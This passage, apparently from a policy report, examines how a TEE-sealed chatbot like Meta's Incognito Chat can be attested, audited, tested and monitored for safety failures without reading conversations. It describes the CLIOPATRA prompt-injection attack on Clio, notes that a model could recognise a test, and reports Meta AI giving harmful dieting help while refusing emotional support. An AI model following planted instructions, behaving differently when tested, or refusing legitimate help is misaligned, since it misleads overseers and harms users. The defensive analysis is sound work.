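A test result applies only to the version of the chatbot that was tested. If a developer measures a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 on Monday and rewrites the system prompt on Tuesday, the figure describes a system no longer in use. Users of most online services can't detect such a change, because they see only the answers. A sealed service that runs in TEEs can make it detectable, because the attestation a phone checks to confirm that the service is private also identifies the software that will handle the conversation.

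### From a file to a signature

The digital fingerprints in an attestation are *hashes*, short codes that a program calculates from a file. Changing one number in a model that contains billions of them gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), whose third version appeared in October 2026, describes how hashes link a file on Meta's computers to a conversation on a user's phone:

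1. Meta calculates the hash of each *artifact*, meaning any security-relevant file that the service loads, such as a program, a model, a system prompt or a set of thresholds.
2. Meta sends the hash to Cloudflare, which adds it to a log with a date and a serial number and returns a signed receipt.
3. When a server starts, the AMD chip hashes the first layer of software. That layer contains the expected hash of the next one, which checks the programs, models and prompts against their receipts before loading them.
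4. When a phone connects, the server bundles the receipts together. The chip signs a report containing its own measurement and the hash of the bundle.
5. Along with its other checks on the chip and the connection, the phone confirms that the report matches the bundle and that Cloudflare signed the receipts. It rejects any artifact that has expired or that Meta has revoked.

If someone at Meta replaced the tested model with a cheaper one, the new file would not match the receipt, so the server would refuse to load it. Meta could get a receipt for the new file, but the log would then show when the new model appeared. Meta can also revoke a model. It publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours, so a revoked model should stop working for everyone within about a day.

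Relying on the log requires trusting Cloudflare. Many public logs use a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that exposes any later change to an old entry, but Meta acknowledges that this log is a simple list kept by Cloudflare. Bakos Lang and colleagues, who audited the system for NCC Group, found some of Meta's earlier wording on this point slightly misleading.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it behaves as it should. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, adds that a developer has to measure everything that affects behaviour, and at the right moment. If the developer hashes a model before a step such as compression, two models that behave differently could share a hash. Attestation also depends on the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from chips of this kind.

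### What outsiders can open

Meta divides its artifacts into two classes. Programs, revocation lists and the identities of authorised servers are *auditable*, so eligible researchers can download them, inspect them and run them in conditions close to the live service's. Models and system prompts are *private*. Meta logs their hashes but withholds their contents. The thresholds for Incognito Chat's filters have their own log entry but don't clearly fit either class.

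Outsiders can therefore check privacy far better than safety. To check whether the service stores conversations, a researcher can examine the programs that handle them for code that writes to a disk or opens a network connection. The model's weights hardly matter for this, because Meta stores them in a format that can't contain code. Web search is an exception, since the model chooses the words that leave the TEE. But to find out how the service treats a suicidal user, the researcher would need the weights, the prompt and the thresholds. A hash can prove that a file hasn't changed, but not that the model is safe.

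Gloria Z asks whether weights can stay private without undermining an audit, and leaves the question open. Secrecy may do no harm, because the weights are only numbers that a checked program operates on. It may also be impossible to judge whether software is correct when part of it is hidden. The first answer seems nearly right when the audit is checking privacy, and the second when it is checking safety.

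Anyone with access to Incognito Chat can at least test the live service, for example by asking it 200 questions about medicines and having a doctor mark the answers. Attestation makes such a test more trustworthy than it would be on an ordinary website. Meta doesn't know who is asking and can't steer a particular user to a particular server, so it would struggle to give known testers a better-behaved model than everyone else gets. The model could still recognise the questions as a test. Meta also limits how many requests a user can make, and outsiders can't switch off the filters to see what the model would do without them.

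WhatsApp users can turn on reports that record which artifacts the servers loaded. These could matter in a lawsuit, where an expert may want to question a preserved copy of the model. If the family had such a report, a court could order Meta to produce the model, hash it and check the result against the hash in the report. The reports are off by default. They also omit messages that are no longer available, so they would probably not contain the words of an Incognito chat. Meta would also need to have kept the old model. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested depositing private artifacts with a third party, which would remove the need to rely on Meta to keep them.

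### Publishing the weights, as Scam Alert does

Meta was much more open with Scam Alert, the WhatsApp feature that looks for signs of fraud in messages from people outside the user's contacts. Meta publishes the classifier's weights, so researchers can run exactly the model that users have on their phones. It also logs the hash of every version, including experimental ones, before any phone can download it. Phones assign themselves to experiments at random, which prevents Meta from choosing who gets a particular version.

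Meta's stated reason for publishing the weights is to let researchers confirm that the model looks for scams and nothing else. That is mainly a privacy concern, but researchers can also use the weights to test safety. Suppose a researcher runs the classifier on 10,000 scam messages and 10,000 harmless ones, at the app's threshold. If it misses 800 scams and flags 50 harmless messages, the researcher has measured a miss rate of 8 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. The logged hash shows that the same classifier is on users' phones. Meta plans to extend its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, to cover ways of evading the model.

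Meta calls the Scam Alert model "simple enough to publish for independent review". It gives each message a score, which researchers can compare with the right answer. A general chatbot is harder to test because it can write an unlimited number of replies to the same question, and people may disagree about which are acceptable. Publishing the chatbot's weights would make testing much easier, but anyone could then train it to stop refusing harmful requests, which is a serious risk with a model as capable as Muse Spark. A scammer who downloads Scam Alert gains only a way to check whether a message will get past it. The weights of a large general model are also commercially valuable, and competitors could run them without paying for the training.

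A provider could publish some of its filters and keep the main model private. A weapons classifier would be a poor choice, because attackers could test unlimited prompts against it on their own computers. A suicide classifier is a better candidate, since people in a crisis are not usually trying to defeat it. Researchers could then measure how often the filter misses a dangerous message, but not how well the chatbot replies to the messages that get through.

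### What the two audits examined

Two security firms examined Private Processing before Meta launched it for message summaries. Six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with two weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, 2025). They assumed the attackers were Meta insiders with physical access to the servers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Trail of Bits, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity.

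Some of these flaws could have let the running software differ from the logged software without detection. Servers read a settings file after the chip had taken its measurement, so an insider could have used that file to load malicious code while the attestation still looked valid. Attestation reports were not tied to a particular connection, so an attacker who had compromised one server could have reused its report indefinitely. The hashes of private artifacts, which include the models, did not reflect how the files were arranged, and a check on these artifacts could fail without anyone noticing.

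Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. According to Trail of Bits, it deliberately left the other eight open, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons. Of the eight high-severity issues, Meta fully resolved six and partly resolved two.

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review in the first half of 2025. Bakos Lang and colleagues assessed seven promises, including that Meta can't read users' data, doesn't keep it and can't target a particular person. Meta fixed 16 of their 21 findings, accepted the risk of four and had not yet fixed the last.

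Neither firm reported testing the models' answers for harm. Hess and colleagues set out to answer questions about privacy, security and transparency. NCC Group came closer, because its staff read the system prompts and judged the prompts and the choice of models fit for their tasks. They thought a specialised model might write better summaries, but considered this a matter of quality that did not increase the risk to users. That is reasonable for a tool that summarises a family's messages, but a bad answer is one of the main risks of a chatbot that people ask about overdoses.

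The audits also covered only the summariser, about a year before Incognito Chat launched. NCC Group warned that even the summariser's code might change before release. Both firms expected further reviews, and NCC Group wanted a precise framework for them, partly to show that the private models and prompts behave as Meta says. An assessor who receives these two reports as evidence about Incognito Chat should ask which hashes in today's log they cover, since they probably cover very few.

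### Signed test results

An auditor could test a private model without seeing it if the test ran inside a TEE. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The auditor first agrees on the test with a regulator. A fresh TEE then proves its identity by attestation, the provider sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test and releases one overall score. The hardware signs a statement containing that score and the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and the TEE publishes the statement in a log.

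The second half of the protocol checks that the model serving users is the one that was scored. The TEE that serves the public fetches the signed statement and loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the statement. Each answer can carry a signature linking it to the audited model, and the user could later show that signature to a regulator.

The provider never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them. That protection would weaken if the provider could submit hundreds of slightly different models and compare their scores, so a regulator should limit the number of submissions.

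Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, using TEEs without access to a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. They compressed the model to four bits per weight to fit it into the TEE.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Toxic answers | Correct knowledge answers |
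|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in a TEE | $5.80 | 1.84 | 2.4% | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 | 2.0% | 52.6% |
| GPU, no TEE, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 2.6% | 58.9% |

The signed test cost about 48 times as much as an ordinary one, mostly because it ran without a GPU. That multiplied the price by about 22, and the TEE slightly more than doubled it again.

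Even so, the price is affordable. Suppose a provider runs 3,000 simulated conversations with suicidal adults, at 2,000 tokens each. At the prototype's rates, they would cost about $350, compared with $7 on the GPU. Speed is a bigger problem, because one TEE would take 38 days and the GPU about eight hours. The provider could finish in a day by using 38 TEEs, but only if the model is small enough to fit in each one.

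Newer hardware has removed much of this obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in TEE support would reduce the overhead to about five times. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models of up to 397 billion parameters on a machine with eight of these GPUs. With careful configuration, protection slowed answering by only about 1 to 3 percent, although with standard settings the slowdown could be 30 to 40 percent. Their employer, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in this result, and they did not check whether the protection was secure. Their figures also exclude start-up and attestation time. Still, the results are evidence that a developer of a large model can no longer reject signed tests because of the computing overhead.

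A signed score is still only as reliable as the test that produced it. By the rule of three, 500 prompts without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 0.6 percent. The score also applies only to the exact model in the TEE. In the prototype, that was the compressed version, which answered fewer knowledge questions correctly than the full model.

For a chatbot, the signed statement should cover the system prompt, the classifiers and the thresholds as well as the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a 2026 paper, describes something similar that Microsoft already does for privacy. Microsoft's Azure cloud publishes a list of the model, software and system prompt versions approved for its confidential service. A safety regulator could require the same list with a test score beside each approved combination of versions.

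Signed results suit tests for some harms better than others. A TEE can run a fixed set of medical questions, or a simulated suicidal user together with the model that grades the replies, and the signed statement can include the hashes of each. In weapons tests, attestation could confirm which version of the system the testers attacked, but not how skilled they were.

### When a change should void the evidence

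Meta logs each kind of artifact separately so that it can update one without the others. As Meta describes the phone's checks, any combination of valid artifacts would pass. If three models, four system prompts and five sets of thresholds were all unexpired, they could form 60 combinations. If Meta had tested only five of those, the other 55 could still run undetected. Models stay valid for months, so an untested combination could easily run by accident. Meta could prevent this by logging a single list of tested combinations and having the phone reject all others.

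Not every change makes every earlier result worthless. The table gives a reasonable starting point for a safety case.

| Change | Evidence to discard | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | All tests of its answers and abilities, and all attacks on the system | Results for prompt classifiers on a fixed set of prompts |
| New system prompt | Tests of the complete system | Tests of what the model can do with its safeguards removed |
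| New classifier | Error rates and attacks on the system | Tests of the model alone |
| Higher threshold, so less blocking | Miss rates and attack times | False-refusal rates, as an upper limit |
| Lower threshold, so more blocking | False-refusal rates | Miss rates, as an upper limit |
| New operating system or serving software | The privacy review of the parts that changed | Tests of answers, if a repeated sample gives matching results |

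The system prompt needs particular care because it is easy to edit. One added sentence, such as an instruction to keep answers short, could remove the crisis number from thousands of replies. A new classifier threshold is the quickest change to check. If the developer stored the classifier's score for every test prompt, it can recalculate the misses and false refusals in minutes. However, attackers may find new ways past a more lenient filter.

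Seemingly harmless changes to the serving software can also affect a model's answers. Such differences caused most of the large errors in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4. After such a change, the developer should repeat part of each test and rerun in full any test whose results differ by more than chance would explain.

A rule that requires new tests before every change could also make a service less safe. SecureBio took 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, and a provider that had to wait that long to fix a known jailbreak would leave it open in the meantime. The rule should therefore let a provider tighten a filter immediately and test it afterwards, but require tests before it loosens one. The later tests should still have a deadline, perhaps two weeks, because a tighter filter may also turn away people who are asking for help.

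## Learning about failures after release without reading conversations

A provider can tighten a filter or withdraw a model within about a day, but only if it knows that something is wrong. Staff who can read conversations might learn this from flagged ones. A provider that can't read them has to rely on what users choose to send it, totals that don't identify individuals, its own test questions and news from outside.

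### User reports

The simplest method is a button that lets users send the provider an exchange they think it should see. The phone already holds the decrypted text, so the TEE doesn't have to release anything. The only people who lose privacy are those who press the button and anyone they mentioned in the chat. A report can also include only part of a chat. When users report that WhatsApp's Scam Alert flagged a trustworthy chat, Meta lets them share just the last five messages received.

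User reports arrive slowly, though. Suppose a chatbot has ten serious failures a day and users report 1 percent of them. The chance that nobody reports any of *n* failures is 0.99^n, which falls to 5 percent at about 300 failures. The provider therefore has to wait about 30 days for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one report. This is the rule of three again, and the number of failures before the first report depends only on the reporting rate.

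| Share of failures that users report | Days for a 95% chance of one report | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 30 | 300 |
| 6% | 5 | 50 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 15 |

The 6 percent row matches the typical reporting rate for the side effects of medicines. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for side effects and checked how many reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent had not. Even for serious reactions, the median share unreported was 80 percent in five studies of general practice and 95 percent in five studies of hospitals.

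Chatbot users may well be worse at reporting failures than health professionals are at reporting side effects. Health professionals are trained to recognise side effects, but *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review which found that their knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting. A user who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot may never find out that it was wrong, and a user who wanted instructions for a weapon has no reason to report getting them.

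If a filter wrongly blocks 50,000 conversations a day and 1 percent of those users complain, the provider gets 15,000 complaints about refusals in the 30 days it takes to receive about three reports of serious failures. The provider needs a way to separate the two, such as asking users to choose between "refused to help" and "gave a harmful answer". It could also show the report button prominently under replies about health or self-harm. If that raised the reporting rate for serious failures from 1 to 6 percent, three reports would arrive in about five days instead of 30.

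### Totals with noise added

Scam Alert also sends Meta some statistics automatically. Each phone counts how many warnings it showed and how often the user then trusted the sender, or blocked and reported them. At a random time, the phone sends these counts, without any identifier, through an outside relay to a TEE. Software there combines them with counts from other phones, discards the originals, suppresses any total with too few contributors and adds random noise. Meta receives only the noisy totals.

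The noise provides *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about one person. Adding or removing that person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε (about 2.7 at ε = 1), apart from a tiny allowance called δ. If each person can add at most one to a total, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 is enough for ε = 1.

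That is negligible beside a count in the thousands, but each further release about the same people uses up more of the permitted ε, known as the privacy budget. Suppose the budget for a year is 1 and the same person could be counted every day. With the simplest accounting, a daily total gets only 1/365 of the budget, and its noise has a standard deviation of about 516, far too large to detect ten failures a day. A monthly total, to which each person could add at most one, would have noise of about 17. The month's 300 failures would then be detectable, but only after the month ended. Better accounting reduces the noise but doesn't remove the trade-off between privacy and speed.

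Meta's chatbot has no such totals. An exact count can reveal a single result, which is one reason to hide even a total. If a server handles one conversation between two readings and its count of blocked replies rises from 41 to 42, Meta knows that the filter blocked a reply in that conversation. Meta has designed Private Processing so that its staff can't observe anything that would let them infer a classifier's output. This rule doesn't mention totals, and elsewhere the white paper allows services to export numerical counters after a rigorous review, because they contain no user data. A plain counter of blocked replies would fit that description but still break the rule.

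Combining counts from many users and adding noise would solve this, and Meta has already built a system that does so for Scam Alert. The phone could do the counting, since it receives every refusal. The TEE would attach a hidden label such as "refused: self-harm" to its reply, and the phone would add one to a daily count. The main privacy risk is that someone who searched the phone might find the count, which would have to stay there after the chat had disappeared.

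A count of refusals would reveal a broken filter or an overcautious new version within a day or so. It could also show how often the chatbot referred people to crisis services, which California's SB 243 will require some operators to report. But it would be little help in detecting changes in harmful conversations. At threshold A in the earlier example, a classifier blocks 90 harmful conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones each day. If a new jailbreak let all 90 through, the total would fall by less than 0.2 percent, and nobody would notice. If the number of harmful conversations tripled, the total would rise by less than 0.4 percent.

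Counting conversations by score would be more useful. Suppose 60 of the 100 harmful conversations score above 0.999, along with one in a million harmless ones, or about ten a day. The daily count above 0.999 would normally be 70, and it would rise to 190 if harmful conversations tripled. A provider could use this count to estimate the base rate, which it otherwise has to guess. But counting scores cannot reveal harmful conversations to which the classifier mistakenly gives low scores.

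Users' next actions can help detect false refusals. In Scam Alert, the share of people who trust a flagged sender is a rough measure of false alarms. A chatbot provider might similarly measure how often people immediately rephrase a refused question, although attackers do that too. Meta also uses the Scam Alert totals to compare experimental versions of the model. A chatbot provider could give a new version to 1 percent of users and stop the trial if refusals or reports in that group rose sharply.

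### Automated summaries of use

Totals measure only what someone thought to count. Anthropic built Clio to find problems nobody had anticipated (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). One model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar descriptions, and another model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a last model removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysts see the groups that remain. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

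Anthropic used Clio to check its safety classifiers against real use. Another model rated how worrying each conversation was, and staff looked for groups of conversations where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a group of requests for role-play "with sensitive themes", they flagged only 31 percent of conversations. The provider of a sealed service would want to know about misses and false refusals like these.

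Clio is much weaker on rare failures, and Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. If 10 in 10 million conversations contained a failure, a sample of 250,000 would most likely contain none. Clio can also group conversations wrongly. Anthropic, which has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, let three outside research teams use it on samples of about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). When the teams worded questions poorly, the tool put conversations in misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because no one could read the conversations. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there failed on real Claude traffic.

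Clio runs on conversations that Anthropic can read, so using it on a sealed service would require moving the whole process into a TEE. Google has done much of this for Recorder, its phone app for transcribing speech. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that phones encrypt some transcripts from users who have agreed to help improve the app. A small language model in a TEE sorts each transcript into a category such as "business meeting", and only totals with random noise added come out. The model can also grade another model's work there, for example by judging whether a summary was accurate.

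That grading could give a sealed provider an estimate of its misses. A model in the TEE would read each finished conversation and answer a question such as "Did the chatbot encourage self-harm?" The model's own mistakes would limit the estimate's accuracy. If it raised a false alarm once in 1,000 conversations, 10 million conversations a day would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and ten real failures would barely change the total. The sealed provider couldn't have someone read the flagged conversations to find those ten, as a provider with access to them could.

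The method works better on one subject at a time. Suppose 100,000 conversations a month involve suicidal thoughts and the chatbot mishandles one in 1,000. The grader would count about 100 real failures and 100 false alarms. If a new version failed ten times as often, the monthly count would rise from about 200 to about 1,100, an increase that would be easy to notice.

Google's system sorts transcripts into categories, whereas Clio can find groups that nobody expected. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a pipeline that can also find such groups with formal privacy guarantees. It applies differential privacy when it groups conversations and picks out keywords, before a language model writes the summaries. So a version of Clio in a TEE looks feasible. Incognito Chat would have to pass each conversation to the summarising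 software before the session ended, and Meta would have to either analyse conversations on the spot or revise its promise not to save them.

The formal guarantee matters because Clio's original safeguards can fail together. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio using invented medical chats. Their attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and submits many fake chats that resemble that person's. Clio groups the real chat with the fake ones, which contain hidden instructions telling the summarising model to reveal the person's illness. The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of target chats, and the illnesses it named were almost always correct. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described further defences. An outside audit of its pilot later failed to identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that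 the auditors did not consider an attacker who plants conversations.

### Asking the live service questions

A provider can also use its own chatbot as a customer would, by asking questions from an ordinary account and grading the answers. This doesn't reduce users' privacy. If the chatbot fails on one question in 1,000, a provider that asks 3,000 questions a day has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure within a day. Daily tests are well suited to catching accidental damage from an update, such as a system prompt edit that removes the crisis number. They can't find failures in kinds of conversation that the testers never imagined.

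Outsiders can do the same. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested the readable form of Meta AI on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the separate app. Its researchers used accounts with teenagers' ages and played curious, vulnerable and provocative characters. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes using both single questions and longer exchanges, based on what young people ask. The group worked with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation, according to *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), and its tests covered self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content and dangerous advice.

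Common Sense Media advised against anyone under 18 using Meta AI because of how it performed in tests. *Meta AI* describes testers who explicitly disclosed self-harm and got no crisis resources. The chatbot helped plan five days of eating 1,200 calories, running five miles and taking no solid food, and it agreed that a tester should eat a flower that "looks delicious". Yet it often refused requests for emotional support. It also remembered one tester's weight-loss goals and kept returning to them.

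These examples prove that the failures could happen, and a developer could have acted on them at once. But the assessment doesn't say how many conversations the researchers held, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. The researchers didn't need Meta's records, so they could test Incognito Chat the same way. It keeps no memory between sessions, which should prevent the problem with weight-loss goals. The researchers would also need adult characters, because the service asks users to confirm their age.

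Smaller tests have similar strengths and limits. CCDH (2026), a group that researches online harm, describes asking ChatGPT 20 questions from three accounts in the names of 13-year-olds, over two hours of conversation. At the other extreme, a Meta contractor used dummy accounts to test competitors' chatbots, and some of the messages were written as if by teenagers in distress. One round used more than 45,000 prompts, according to eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*. If 45,000 representative prompts produced no failures, the tester could rule out a failure rate above one in 15,000. Meta evidently can organise tests on that scale, and could publish the results of similar tests of its own sealed service.

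### Evidence from outside the service

Some failures become known only through their consequences. Lawsuits bring out detailed evidence, but slowly. The first Tumbler Ridge families sued 11 weeks after the shooting, and suits over sealed chats would probably take longer, if families brought them at all.

Health statistics are even slower and far too coarse. In a country with 50,000 suicides a year, chance alone moves the annual figure by a few hundred, so if a chatbot contributed to 100 more deaths, the increase would be undetectable. More specific sources are better. For example, poison centres could ask callers where they got their information. If three callers in one week named the same chatbot and the same wrong dose, that would be strong evidence of a failure. This would take days instead of years, and the callers would be volunteering the information to someone trying to help them.

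Users can also save answers themselves. TechRepublic points out that nothing prevents someone from copying or photographing an answer in Incognito Chat. If a user sent Meta even one screenshot of a bad answer, its engineers could put the same question to the same version of the system a few thousand times and measure how often the bad answer came back, without reading anyone else's conversation.

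### Withdrawing and repairing a model

Once Meta has confirmed a failure, it can redirect traffic away from the affected servers, tighten the filter thresholds without changing the model, or revoke the faulty version. Revoking that version also prevents someone from restarting it by mistake.

| Response | Likely time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a blocking threshold | Hours | More false refusals |
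| Return to the previous model | Hours to a day | The old model's own faults come back |
| Switch off the service | Hours | Everyone loses it, including people in a crisis |
| Retrain the model or classifier | Weeks | More failures in the meantime, unless another measure covers the gap |

Delays in noticing a problem usually matter much more than delays in fixing it. If a model fails ten times a day and 1 percent of failures are reported, 300 failures may occur before the first report. Taking a day to withdraw the model adds ten more. A provider would therefore gain more from better reporting and daily probes than from a faster revocation list.

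Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a faulty model has been withdrawn. TechRepublic reports that when the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public log in May 2026, thirty were still at their first entry and ten had not been started. This does not mean Meta could read any chats, but a log in that condition would have been little help to someone checking for a withdrawal.

As Meta describes the system, Meta decides whether to withdraw a model. The company loses users and revenue if it switches the service off, while the evidence against the model may be one screenshot that could be fake. A rule written before release would make the decision depend less on how decision-makers feel that day. Suppose the chatbot normally fails one test question in 3,000, and the provider asks it 3,000 a day. The provider could promise to restore the previous version whenever the chatbot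 fails five or more in one day. Chance alone would trigger this rule about once a year. If the failure rate rose tenfold, the rule would trigger within a day 97 percent of the time.

Someone outside the company should also be able to see the probe results, because a provider can dismiss a bad day's results as a fluke. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. But the Commission can act in time only if it receives the evidence. The provider can fix the model and, as the duty to warn after sale may require, post a warning to every user, but it can't contact the particular people who received the dangerous answer.

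### Whether these channels could become surveillance

Critics can reasonably say that a provider that starts by counting refusals may end up watching people. Anthropic's Clio software already produces either anonymous statistics or leads on individuals, depending on its settings. For research, Anthropic drops small groups and removes private details. For safety work, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic has used Clio this way to ban networks of spammers, and it discloses the practice.

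Incognito Chat has a channel that could expand in the same way. Meta already receives the chatbot's web searches in plain text, so it could count how many concern overdoses and might learn something useful about what people ask. But users accepted that channel to get search results. If Meta used it for monitoring without telling them, they would have good reason to distrust the next channel it proposed.

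Designers try to prevent this by letting the user's phone enforce the limits. In Scam Alert, the phone checks the privacy settings of every request for data and refuses if the noise or the minimum group size is too small. Meta also can't shrink an experimental group after announcing it. Users can switch the feature off. In Google's system, each upload carries a list of the software allowed to process it, and a key service inside a TEE gives the decryption key only to that software. The key service also tracks how often the data has been used, so an operator can't average away the noise by repeating a query. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* adds a cryptographic layer, so privacy does not depend on the hardware alone.

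These limits are a strong barrier to reading one person's chats but a weaker one to asking new questions about everyone. According to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), the list attached to an upload does not fix the exact question that the language model will answer. A safety team could therefore ask about a failure it has just heard of, but an operator could also switch from counting mishandled crises to counting criticism of a government. The noise would protect each individual, but not a group whose opinions someone wanted to measure. Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge that their system doesn't yet protect against leaks through the timing of computations or the size of encrypted files.

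A sealed chatbot could use a stricter version. The provider would publish a short list of counts, such as refusals and grader alarms by topic, and build the list into software whose fingerprint the phone checks. Adding a count would require a new entry in the public log, where privacy researchers could object before many people had installed the update. This would slow the search for unexpected failures by days or weeks. A determined company or a government with a court order could still change the app, but they would have difficulty doing it secretly.
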